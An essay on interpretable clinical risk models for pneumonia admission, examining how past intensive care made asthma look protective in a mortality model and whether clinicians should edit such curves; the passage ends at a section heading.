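# Should physicians edit a risk model because of what its explanation shows? Duty of care and readable models in hospital admission

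## Hospital admission, risk models and models a clinician can read

When an adult catches pneumonia outside hospital, a doctor has to decide whether to admit them or treat them at home. Clinical risk models help with that decision. They are formulas that turn a patient's recorded features, such as age, pulse and blood results, into a predicted probability of a bad outcome, here death. A clinician can read some of these models term by term, and may find a term that looks dangerous. In the best-known case, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The clinician can then change that term by hand, and the change applies to every patient the hospital scores afterwards. Whether a clinician should do this depends on what the model is for, so this section starts with the admission decision.

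### A bed or home

Community-acquired pneumonia causes 1.2 million emergency department visits and 41,210 deaths a year in the United States (Bai and Loeb, 2025, *Community-Acquired Pneumonia in Adults*). In the UK, it leads to more than 100,000 hospital admissions a year, and about one in ten of these patients dies in hospital (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026, *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support*).

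Staying at home with pneumonia can be dangerous because the illness can worsen quickly, and a patient at home would have to travel to get oxygen, intravenous drugs or intensive care. Some patients cannot keep tablets down, and some have nobody at home who would notice if they became confused.

The risks of a hospital bed are easier to overlook. On any given day in 2023, about 1 in 38 American hospital patients had an infection associated with their care, according to the CDC (2026), the US public health agency. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* reports injuries from care, called adverse events, in nearly one in four admissions, and about a quarter of those events were preventable. Older patients may also lose the ability to manage an everyday task alone, such as washing or dressing, during their stay. Doctors call this hospital-associated disability, and *Physical exercises to prevent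 and rehabilitate hospital-associated disability in hospitalised older people* cites a figure of 30% among older adults.

None of these numbers describes pneumonia patients who could have gone home, and frail people probably suffer more of these mishaps wherever they are, so we can't use the numbers to estimate the harm that admission would do to one patient with a mild case. They do show that we can't assume admission is harmless. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) went further and held that for low-risk patients, treatment at home is both safer and cheaper. Hatton and colleagues note that most patients also prefer it.

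### The admission threshold and the bedside scores

A hospital uses a risk model by setting an admission threshold, the predicted risk above which it admits a patient. At a threshold of 1%, it will fill beds with people who would have recovered at home, while at 15% it will send home some people who then die there. Statistics alone cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on how many unnecessary admissions the hospital will accept to prevent one such death.

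Doctors already use thresholds of this kind, in scores they can work out at the bedside. The main guidelines recommend either the Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI) or CURB-65, which is named for its items: confusion, urea, respiratory rate, blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Both grade severity by the risk of death within 30 days, but they differ a good deal in what they count, as a comparison by Hatton and colleagues shows.

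| | Pneumonia Severity Index | CURB-65 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | Age, sex, nursing home residence | Age 65 or over |
| Examination | Mental state, respiratory rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature, pulse | New confusion; respiratory rate of 30 or more; systolic pressure below 90 or diastolic 60 or below |
| Blood tests | Urea, pH, glucose, haematocrit, sodium, oxygen | Urea above 7 mmol/l |
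| Chest X-ray | Fluid around the lung | Nothing |
| Other illnesses | Cancer, liver disease, heart failure, cerebrovascular disease, kidney disease | Nothing |

Neither score has an item for asthma.

Michael Fine and colleagues derived the PSI from the records of 14,199 adult inpatients and published it in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997). Its items add different numbers of points, such as 20 for low sodium and 10 for a low haematocrit. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* recommends treatment at home for patients with up to 70 points, whose risk of death is below 1%, and for those with 71 to 90 points, whose risk is below 5%. It recommends admission for patients with 91 to 130 points, whose risk is 5 to 15%, and for those with more than 130, whose risk is higher still.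 In effect, the threshold for admission is a risk of death near 5%. Because the index was derived entirely from inpatients, the death rates behind it are for patients who received hospital care.

CURB-65 gives one point for each of its five items. *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003), which introduced it, draws on data from 1,068 patients in the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands. The proportion of patients who died within 30 days was 0.7% at a score of 0, 3.2% at 1, 3% at 2, 17% at 3 and 57% at 5. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, advises hospital doctors to consider sending patients home at 0 or 1 and admitting them at 3 or more. At 2, the options include a ward, a same-day emergency unit and hospital-level care at home. NICE's first threshold therefore separates patients scoring 1 from patients scoring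 2, though the two groups died at almost the same rate in the original data. That similarity may be chance, because so few patients in each group died, but it suggests that thresholds depend considerably on convention.

Both sets of guidelines recommend using the score to supplement a doctor's judgement, not replace it. In *Diagnosis and Treatment of Adults with Community-acquired Pneumonia*, the guideline of two American specialist societies, Metlay, Waterer and colleagues (2019) prefer the PSI, partly because randomized trials support its safety. They also list reasons to admit a patient whom the index classes as low risk: inability to take anything by mouth, cognitive impairment, substance abuse, severe other illness and poor physical function. NICE adds the patient's preferences, home conditions and the help available there.

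Hatton and colleagues are more critical. They argue that a score for 30-day mortality gives a crude estimate of one part of the decision, which should depend on how much the patient stands to gain or lose from being in hospital. Both scores are less accurate in younger and in older patients. Doctors often don't use them. In the UK, staff record a CURB-65 score at the first review for only about a quarter of patients.

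### A model made of curves

Metlay and colleagues find the PSI crude in another respect. Every systolic pressure below 90 counts as abnormal, and counts the same, whether the reading is 88 or 60. A generalized additive model (GAM) can replace such steps with curves. Its prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, sometimes with added terms for pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues write it like this:

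g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The outcome y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so E[y], its expected value, is the probability of death for a patient with the given features. Each xⱼ is one feature, such as age. The function fⱼ is that feature's risk curve, which gives the amount to add to or subtract from the total for each value of the feature. The function fᵢⱼ does the same for each combination of values of two features. One such pair in the pneumonia model is age and cancer, and among patients with cancer, the youngest get the largest addition. The constant b₀ is the total before any of these amounts are added or subtracted.

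The link function, g, converts a probability p to log-odds, where g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The model adds its terms on the log-odds scale because that scale has no upper limit, whereas three additions of 40% would take a patient's probability past 100%. Logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

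The computer converts a total s back into a probability using p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of −2.197 gives 10%, close to the 10.86% of patients who died in the pneumonia data. Because the total is on the log-odds scale, adding 1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. Adding 1 raises a probability of 10% to 23%, and a probability of 50% to 73%.

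The age curve, for example, subtracts about 0.25 from the log-odds for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for patients aged 85 and over. If the baseline risk is 10% and every other term is zero, the model predicts a risk of 8.0% for a 40-year-old and 13.6% for an 86-year-old.

Amounts of that size can change whether a patient is admitted. Suppose a hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 5%, which is −2.94 in log-odds. A patient whose terms add up to −2.8 has a predicted risk of 5.7% and is admitted. If one more term subtracts 0.3, the total falls to −3.1 and the risk to 4.3%, so the patient is sent home.

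The full pneumonia model has 56 terms, made up of 46 single features and 10 pairs of features that the fitting procedure picked from 1,035 possible pairs. The curves come from boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. Caruana and colleagues call their model a GA2M, though researchers now call a GAM of this kind an explainable boosting machine (EBM).

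They compared it with other methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. On 4,352 patients held out of training, their model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. The differences are small, as they acknowledge. More importantly, using a model with visible curves did not require giving up accuracy on this task.

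AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it can fail to detect errors that affect admission. Doubling every patient's predicted odds of death would leave the AUC unchanged but move many patients above the threshold for admission.

### Reading a calculation and explaining a black box

A readable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. A GAM's explanation is its calculation, because the curves on the screen show the numbers that the computer adds up. A large neural network is a black box because its arithmetic, though open to anyone with the file, is too long and tangled for a person to follow. Users of a black box therefore rely on a post hoc explanation, which is an approximate account, made after the prediction, of why the model gave it. This account often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

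In their survey *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) point out that a post hoc explanation inherently differs from the way the system works, so a user cannot be sure that it includes everything important. Such explanations can be used with whatever type of model currently performs best, but the mismatch is a serious drawback for someone who wants to correct the model. A clinician who finds a worrying asthma curve in a GAM can remove it by flattening it. If the same pattern appears in a post hoc explanation of a neural network, the clinician has learned something about an imitation of the network, and the network itself may have no single part that corresponds to the pattern.

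Weld defines a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in one feature will change the output, and can reliably alter that response. The definition covers editing a model as well as reading it.

### Override, edit and retraining

An override is a clinician's decision to depart from the model's output for one patient without changing the model. A doctor who admits a patient with a PSI of 60 because she is confused and lives alone has overridden the score, but the advice for the next patient with 60 points stays the same. Such overrides are expected under the guidelines.

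An edit is a manual change to one of a trained model's risk curves, made without retraining. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the editor can set the term to zero, so it no longer affects anyone's score, or make it positive, so it raises the score of every patient with the condition. The other curves stay the same. The edit uses no new data, so the only evidence for the new value is what the editor knows or believes.

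Retraining fits the model again, usually on different data. Weld suggests adding a feature that records whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently, expecting that the new asthma curve would then point upwards. Caruana and colleagues mention the possibility of leaving patients with asthma out of the training data. In retraining, people choose the inputs, and the data determine the new curve. But other curves may also change, because features overlap and refitting redistributes the risk among them.

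These remedies differ most in whom they affect. A doctor who overrides a score is dealing with one patient, whom they can see and check again in an hour. Editing a curve shifts the scores of thousands of people at once, all in the same direction, and the person who edits it will never meet most of them.

Medicine's long-standing rules of non-maleficence and duty of care took shape around a doctor meeting a patient. Non-maleficence is the principle that a clinician should "do no harm", and duty of care is the professional and legal obligation to treat a patient with the skill and caution of a competent clinician. An editor who raises a model's predicted risk for everyone with asthma may save someone who would have died at home, but may also put someone else in hospital who gains nothing and catches an infection there. If the model's risk curve is wrong, leaving it alone also harms patients.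 When does what a clinician sees in a model justify changing it for every future patient?

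## How good past care made asthma look protective

The asthma pattern first appeared in the mid-1990s in the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, which had a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Pneumonia specialists at the University of Pittsburgh and machine-learning researchers from that university and Carnegie Mellon wanted to build a model that would identify which patients with community-acquired pneumonia a doctor could safely treat at home.

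### A project to reduce admissions

Cost was a large part of the motive. In 1994, treating pneumonia cost about $7,517 per patient in hospital and at most $421 at home (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*).

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes what the doctors on the project needed from the model. Ideally, it would use only a few findings, and a physician could work it out on paper. Above all, the doctors had to be able to trust a label of "low risk", which they took to mean that about 99% of the patients who got it should survive.

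A less accurate model can be much better for deciding which patients can go home. Ambrosino and colleagues tested a program that learns if-then rules from patient records. When they weighted its two kinds of error equally, it classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it labeled almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The researchers then weighted a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as a needless high-risk label. Accuracy fell to 45%. The program now labeled 35% of patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died, just under 1%.

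The records came from MedisGroups, a commercial database covering 78 hospitals in 23 states. Between July 1987 and December 1988, these hospitals treated 14,199 adults who met the project's definition of community-acquired pneumonia, and 1,542 of them (10.86%) died. Clinical experts chose 46 features to describe each patient, including asthma. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

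All of these people were hospital inpatients. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) explain in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that the database kept the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours of each stay. Some values therefore date from after the admission decision, when treatment had already begun.

The Pneumonia Severity Index comes from the same patients. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* reports the same number of inpatients, and Cooper, Abraham and colleagues trace the index to 78 US hospitals. Michael Fine, the index's lead author, also co-wrote the project's papers. Fine and his colleagues therefore had data on asthma but left it out of the score.

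### How far ahead the neural networks were

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and that their AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the MedisGroups patients. If those differences were real, choosing a readable model meant giving up accuracy that might have saved lives.

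The wide margin comes from a smaller group of 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated in hospital and some at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues trained 11 models on 1,601 of them to predict what they called a dire outcome, meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Fewer than half of the dire outcomes in the test group included a death.

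The best network scored 0.863. It used multitask learning, which means it learned to predict other things at the same time, such as the length and cost of the hospital stay. Logistic regression scored 0.774, but it had scored 0.829 when the researchers trained it on only 800 patients. Something probably went wrong, since it did worse with twice the data, and Cooper, Abraham and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the way it selected its variables.

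The rule learner also came close to the network. It scored 0.851 with 35 rules, few enough for a doctor to read in one sitting, and the difference was not statistically significant. So most of the wide margin seems to come from a badly fitted regression.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used a measure closer to the admission decision than AUC to compare eight models, including a simpler neural network, on the MedisGroups patients. They used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, whichever model they used. For every share from 10% to 60%, the death rates among the selected patients were within one percentage point of each other across the models. The researchers estimated that a future study would need an average of about 450,000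 patients to tell logistic regression apart from each of the other models.

One percentage point matters somewhat when the target is a 1% death rate, but on this evidence the project lost little by rejecting the networks.

### The rule and the refusal

The rule learner's output was easy to check. A typical rule predicted survival for any patient under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Rich Caruana trained neural networks for the project and later worked at Microsoft. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), he reports that one night the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

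Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the researchers asked about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. At the hospital, doctors treat them as high-risk patients, admit them at once and may send them straight to intensive care. The doctors suggested that this care worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

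This explanation came from experience, which does not establish that it is right. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers do not mention the rule, so the account of its discovery comes from what Caruana and colleagues wrote some twenty years later. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because anyone with the data can look for it again.

The rule was dangerous because the project's planned clinical trial would use a model to help decide who went home. A model that scored asthma as protective would have recommended sending asthma patients home, even though earlier asthma patients had survived because they were in hospital.

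The rule learner had found the pattern, so the neural networks almost certainly had too, since they were trained on the same kind of records. The logistic regression had too, but its version of the pattern was a single number, the weight on asthma, which the researchers could easily edit.

Caruana and colleagues could also have repaired the networks. They mention deleting the asthma feature or relabelling every patient with asthma as a death, though relabelling would raise the predicted risk by confusing receiving care with dying. They decided against using the networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. In their example, doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, so these women die less often than other patients. A network could then learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending pregnant women home, and no one would know in advance.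 The team had no evidence that this had happened, but they couldn't rule it out in a black box. Citing the principle of "do no harm", they went forward only with models they could read, such as logistic regression.

The networks' higher accuracy made the worry worse. A network that predicts better than the rules has probably picked up patterns that the rules missed, and, as with the asthma rule, a pattern can be accurate and still harm patients. Good results on the test patients offered no reassurance, since the same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way.

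A readable model protects patients only if dangerous patterns appear in it and somebody recognizes them, and in this case the team missed some of them.

### The same patients in 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied their GA2M to the MedisGroups patients' data. They used the same features and the same training and test patients as the earlier work so that they could compare results.

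| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| GAM, single features only | 0.8542 |
| GA2M, with ten pairs of features | 0.8576 |

LogitBoost is a boosting method that, unlike the GA2M, doesn't produce a manageable set of curves for a person to read. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana says the new model is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. If those networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02, they would roughly match the new model.

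Much of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came from drawing finer curves for continuous features, which a doctor can read as easily as coarse ones. For the regression, medical experts had divided each continuous feature into ranges, such as ten bands for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M those ranges instead of the original values, its AUC dropped by about 0.01, which is most of its lead.

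The asthma term appeared again, and it still lowered the predicted risk of death. Two other terms, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, also lowered it, and the 1990s team had not recognized them as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients get care earlier and doctors treat them more aggressively. They said they would remove or edit the two terms if further investigation confirmed this. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease to the list.

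According to Caruana, the rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The team had been right to fear that the networks contained other patterns like the asthma rule, but its readable models had not helped it find them. If the logistic regression had been put into use with only its asthma weight corrected, any similar errors in its other weights would have remained.

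Some other curves in the 2015 model also reflect how doctors worked. The model assigns a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. The heart-rate curve is nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored normal values as zero. It also stored missing values as zero, as Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues noted in 1997, so a zero can mean either that a patient's pulse was normal or that nobody recorded it.

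### Risk under past care and risk if sent home

The asthma term is a correct answer to a question that the hospital isn't asking. The records show how often patients died given the treatment that they received, which is their risk under past care. To decide on admission, the hospital needs to know how often they would die without it, their risk if sent home. In symbols, the training data can be used to estimate

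P(death | features, past care)

while the admission decision needs

P(death | features, sent home).

For many patients, the two may be close. They diverge when treatment has a large effect, as the following invented numbers show. Suppose every patient so far has been admitted to hospital, and doctors have given intensive care to those with asthma.

| Invented figures | Risk under past care | Risk if sent home | Difference |
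|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 6% | 20% | 14 points |
| Other patients | 11% | 12% | 1 point |

This hospital's records contain only the outcomes in the past-care column, where the risk is 6% with asthma and 11% without. A model trained on them gives asthma a negative term, about −0.66 in log-odds if asthma is its only feature. If the model could be trained on what would happen at home, the risks would be 20% and 12% and the term would be about +0.61, so the term it learned is nearly the right size but has the wrong sign.

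Suppose the hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. The model predicts 11% for patients without asthma, so they are admitted. It predicts 6% for patients with asthma, so they go home, where 20 in every 100 die instead of the predicted 6.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma. If the hospital admits everyone, 105 die, 6 with asthma and 99 without. If it follows the model and sends only the patients with asthma home, 119 die and it frees 100 beds. If it does the opposite, admitting the patients with asthma and sending the other 900 home, 114 die and it frees 900 beds. Following the model therefore results in 5 more deaths than doing the opposite and avoids 800 fewer admissions, even though the project's purpose was to reduce admissions.

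If the hospital swapped one risk for the other, it would also have to change the threshold. Everyone in the example has a risk above 8% if sent home, so at that threshold the hospital would admit all 1,000. At a threshold of 15%, it would admit the patients with asthma and send the rest home. Strictly speaking, the hospital should look at the difference between the two columns, which shows how much admission lowers a patient's risk. A patient dying of an illness that no hospital can treat has a high risk in either place and may gain little from admission.

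An ordinary test would not expose the problem. About 6% of the held-out patients with asthma would die, as the model predicted, because they too had received intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, makes the general point with an imaginary model that has data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95. Caruana argues that even this model is not safe to use until a human expert understands it and can edit it.

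The doctors gave two causes for the asthma rule, and these have different consequences for admission. Patients with asthma may have done well because they received intensive care, a benefit they would lose if sent home. They may also have done well because they came in early, while the illness was still mild, and they would keep some of that benefit wherever they were treated. In the invented figures, intensive care accounts for the whole benefit. If both causes contributed, the risk for patients sent home would be below 20%, but the records can't show how far below.

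### Why more records would not help

Adding more data of the same kind, which corrects errors in many prediction problems, would only make this wrong estimate more precise. With 100 asthma records, the estimated death rate in the example would typically differ from 6% by about 2.4 percentage points through chance alone. With 10,000 records, it would differ by about 0.24 points. No number of such records would reveal the 20% death rate that patients with asthma would face at home, because none of them has been sent home.

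Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues tested how much their neural network improved with data from more patients. Its error rate barely fell after about 3,000, and they concluded that more records of the same variables from the same population were unlikely to improve the network. But it was predicting risk under past care, so even if its error rate had kept falling, it would have learned nothing about patients at home.

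In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives a simpler example. If a hospital gives all patients with certain heart conditions a baby aspirin every day and never misses a dose, no one can learn from its records what would have happened to those patients without the aspirin. Records contain less evidence about the alternative to a good policy when doctors follow that policy more consistently.

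The project's researchers knew about this gap and acknowledged in both early papers that their data should have included patients treated at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues say they instead assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. This is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, who would probably recover in either place. It fails for patients whose risk is low because of their hospital treatment, and predicted risk alone doesn't distinguish them from patients who would do as well at home.

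Adding patients treated at home to the data helps less than one might expect. The 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax included such people. Of the 686 in the test group, doctors had treated 280 at home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The neural network recommended home for 394, of whom 5 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. It therefore appeared to be at least as safe as the doctors while sending more people home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues estimated that following its recommendations in US emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year.

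But 132 of those 394 patients had been in hospital. The calculation assumes that they would have done just as well at home, and the asthma pattern gives reason to doubt that. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues state this assumption, argue that it is more plausible for patients at very low risk, and call their results preliminary.

Doctors don't choose at random which patients to send home. If they admit everyone with asthma, the records of patients sent home will include no one with asthma, however many hospitals contribute data. If they send a few home, they will pick the ones who look well, based partly on signs that no one enters in a database, such as how easily a patient talks or walks across the room. A model trained on those few would underestimate the danger of sending the rest home.

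A randomized trial would avoid this problem. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues describe the ideal database as one in which chance alone decided who went into hospital and who stayed at home. They reject such a trial as unethical because it would send home some severely ill patients whom doctors would have admitted and who would have done better in hospital. Caruana applies the same objection to asthma. With the invented figures, a trial that randomized 1,000 patients with asthma would send 500 home, and 100 of them would die, compared with 30 of the 500 in hospital. Measuring the 20% death rate at home would therefore mean 70 more deaths than admitting everyone.

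Doctors admit every patient they are certain needs a hospital bed, so the records don't show how such patients would do at home. Sending some of them home as an experiment would fill this gap, but it would be wrong because their doctors are certain they need to be admitted. This objection is much weaker for patients about whom doctors honestly disagree.

Researchers can ethically randomize which doctors receive the model. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues propose doing this, then comparing how the doctors' patients fare and how many stay at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which doctors who could see a model's mortality predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. A trial like this can show whether a model is safe to use overall. It can't show the risk patients with asthma would face if they weren't admitted,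 because doctors in both groups would keep admitting them.

### The same model in an insurer's hands

For some purposes, risk under past care is the right quantity to predict. Caruana gives the example of a health insurer that wants to forecast deaths among its customers so it can set prices and reserve money for the care of those who survive. The insurer doesn't decide who is admitted, and it expects doctors to keep treating asthma as they have, so the asthma term makes its forecast more accurate.

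With the invented figures, an insurer that has 100 customers with asthma and pneumonia should plan for 6 deaths. If someone edited the model to show their risk if sent home, the insurer would plan for 20, which is far too many. A hospital should change this curve but the insurer should not, so nobody can judge the curve by its shape without knowing what the prediction is for.

The insurer's forecast stays accurate only if patients with asthma keep getting the same care. If hospitals began to use the unedited model to decide on admission, they would start sending patients with asthma home, more of those patients would die, and 6% would no longer be the right figure for the insurer either.

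## What a readable model shows and what it leaves unknown

A GAM calculates risk directly from its curves, so the asthma curve is certain to show how the model uses asthma, but it may not be true of patients. The dip would look the same whether it came from a few unusual records, from the way doctors treated patients with asthma or from something about asthma itself.

Caruana and colleagues warn that when a model is easy to read, people are tempted to treat its curves as showing cause and effect, although they only describe correlations. Each curve also describes only one model, trained on one list of features. Retraining with a different list could produce a different curve that describes the new model just as faithfully. A physician who wants to edit a curve needs to know why it has its shape, because the right edit depends on the reason.

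### What may lie behind an odd curve

Caruana and colleagues give five possible causes of an odd detail in a curve: overfitting, correlation with another feature, interaction with another feature, correlation with an unrecorded variable, and a real effect. Their age curve has several such details. It is flat up to age 50, rises slowly to 66, jumps slightly at 67, climbs steeply after that, jumps again at 86, and falls after 100.

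The fall in predicted risk after age 100 is probably overfitting, which means the model learned chance quirks of its training patients. Few patients were over 95, and the error bars at those ages are wide enough that the true risk could be flat. Caruana and colleagues drew the bars by training the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and measuring how much the curve moved. These bars measure only chance variation. Nearly every resampled version would contain patients with asthma who had received the same care as in the original data, so narrow bars around the asthma term would not be evidence about patients at home.

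The error bars are fairly narrow around age 67, so the jump in risk there may be real. Many patients of that era would have retired at about 65, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity, health insurance and willingness to seek care early may have raised their risk. If they are right, an editor who smoothed the curve would hide a real danger. The jump might still be wrong for a hospital in a country where retirement doesn't affect people's insurance.

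Caruana and colleagues find the jump at 86 harder to explain. It may be an artifact, which they could check by training the model on another sample of patients. Or doctors may have raised the risk of death for patients over 85 by treating them differently, perhaps without realizing it. That would be the reverse of the asthma pattern, with worse care making a group's risk look higher than it has to be. Anyone who lowered the curve for this reason would be assuming that doctors will treat these patients better in the future.

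When two features often occur together, it is hard to tell which one a risk belongs to. The pneumonia model has separate terms for asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease, and many patients presumably have more than one. The fitting procedure can divide the risk among these terms in different ways with little change to the predictions. A physician who reads the asthma term alone may therefore misjudge the model's prediction for a typical patient with asthma.

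In an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on another. The risk of death rises with age in patients without cancer but falls with age in those who have it, and the model's pair term for age and cancer shows this. Without that term, the age curve would average the two trends and fit neither group well. The model leaves out most possible pairs, so it may average other trends in this way.

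Missing test results are coded as 0. A missing result for blood urea nitrogen lowers the risk score, probably because doctors are less likely to order the test when a patient seems less ill, an impression nobody recorded. An editor who mistook the 0 for a data error and removed its effect would discard useful information. But that information is useful only while doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way.

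The heart-rate curve is even more fragile, because 91% of patients have a recorded rate of 0 and none has one in the normal range. If a hospital entered everyone's true heart rate, most of its patients would fall in a range where the model had no data. Caruana and colleagues say it isn't clear what risk they would want the model to predict there.

### Testing the intensive-care account

Caruana and colleagues state as fact that intensive care explains the asthma pattern, but they give no figures for it. Data from other hospitals offer a partial test. If the explanation is right, patients with asthma should get more intensive care than other patients, and their survival advantage should shrink where everyone gets the same care.

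Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, compared 2,700 Swiss pneumonia inpatients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease, matching them on age, sex and month of admission. In hospital, 1.4% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 4.8% of the others. The data came from a database of every hospital stay in the country from 2002 to 2010. The study supports the pattern of lower mortality among patients with asthma but does not explain it, because the database had no information on intensive care, steroids or how ill patients were on arrival.

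Dusemund and colleagues tried to test one explanation, that patients with a chronic disease do well because they and their doctors act early. If that were right, patients with heart failure should benefit too, but 12.5% of them died, compared with 9.4% of their matched controls. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because heart failure makes pneumonia more dangerous, which could hide any benefit of acting early.

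Two smaller studies found no advantage for patients with asthma. In Spain, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues followed 4,079 pneumonia patients, 139 of whom had asthma (*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, 2014). Mortality was similar in the two groups, although the patients with asthma were on average nine years younger and were less ill on arrival. With only 139 patients with asthma, a few more or fewer deaths could change that result. Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues found no significant difference in intensive care use or length of hospital stay, but only 11 of their patients had asthma (*Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease*, 2011).

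Studies of asthma and death from COVID-19 give mixed results. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, combined 38 Spanish studies covering 260,351 patients. The odds of death were 22% lower in patients with asthma (pooled odds ratio 0.78). The difference appeared in patients aged 60 and over but not in younger ones. The pooled figures were unadjusted, so other differences between patients with and without asthma, such as sex or other illnesses, may account for part of it.

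*Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* reports a pooled odds ratio of 0.87 from seven studies in Europe, America and Asia. The 95% confidence interval, 0.68 to 1.10, is compatible with both the Spanish result and no effect. Results from single studies vary far more. In one study listed in *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission*, 3.1% of patients with asthma died, compared with 5.4% of those without. In another, the rates were 7.8% with asthma and 2.8% without.

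Asthma doesn't seem to protect people in every emergency. *Presentation, management and mortality after a first MI* reports that, in UK data, 4.8% of patients with asthma died in hospital after a major type of heart attack, compared with 3.2% of other patients. After adjustment for age, sex, smoking and other illnesses, the odds ratio for death was 0.98, with a wide interval.

Few of these studies have data on intensive care. The best support for the doctors' account comes from *Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients* (Dupont, Couffignal and colleagues, 2022), which covers COVID-19 and two influenza seasons at 39 hospitals in and around Paris. Patients with asthma went to intensive care more often than other patients and died less often. But they needed invasive ventilation about as often, so doctors may have been sending them to intensive care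 earlier in the illness. Earlier admission could have saved lives, but it could also mean that the patients with asthma were less ill than the others in intensive care, and they were also younger.

British influenza patients showed the opposite pattern of care. Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, in *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, studied 1,520 patients admitted to 75 hospitals during the 2009 pandemic. Of those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive or high-dependency care, compared with 19.8% of the others. This combined figure should have been higher for patients with asthma if doctors had routinely sent them to intensive care. They were not clearly less ill on arrival, since more of them needed oxygen (36.4% against 26%) and about the same share had pneumonia.

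Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*. Of the 125 patients with stable asthma, 27 (21.6%) died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment for severity and other illnesses, the hazard of death (the rate at which patients died) was still 35% lower for those with asthma. Because all the patients were in intensive care, admission there can't explain the difference, but earlier admission might.

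Huang and colleagues also studied 17 patients who were having an acute asthma attack, 6 of whom died. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the deaths suggest that a single yes-or-no feature for asthma may combine people with very different risks. The pneumonia model has only one such feature, so editing it would shift the score of every patient with asthma by the same amount.

### Rival explanations

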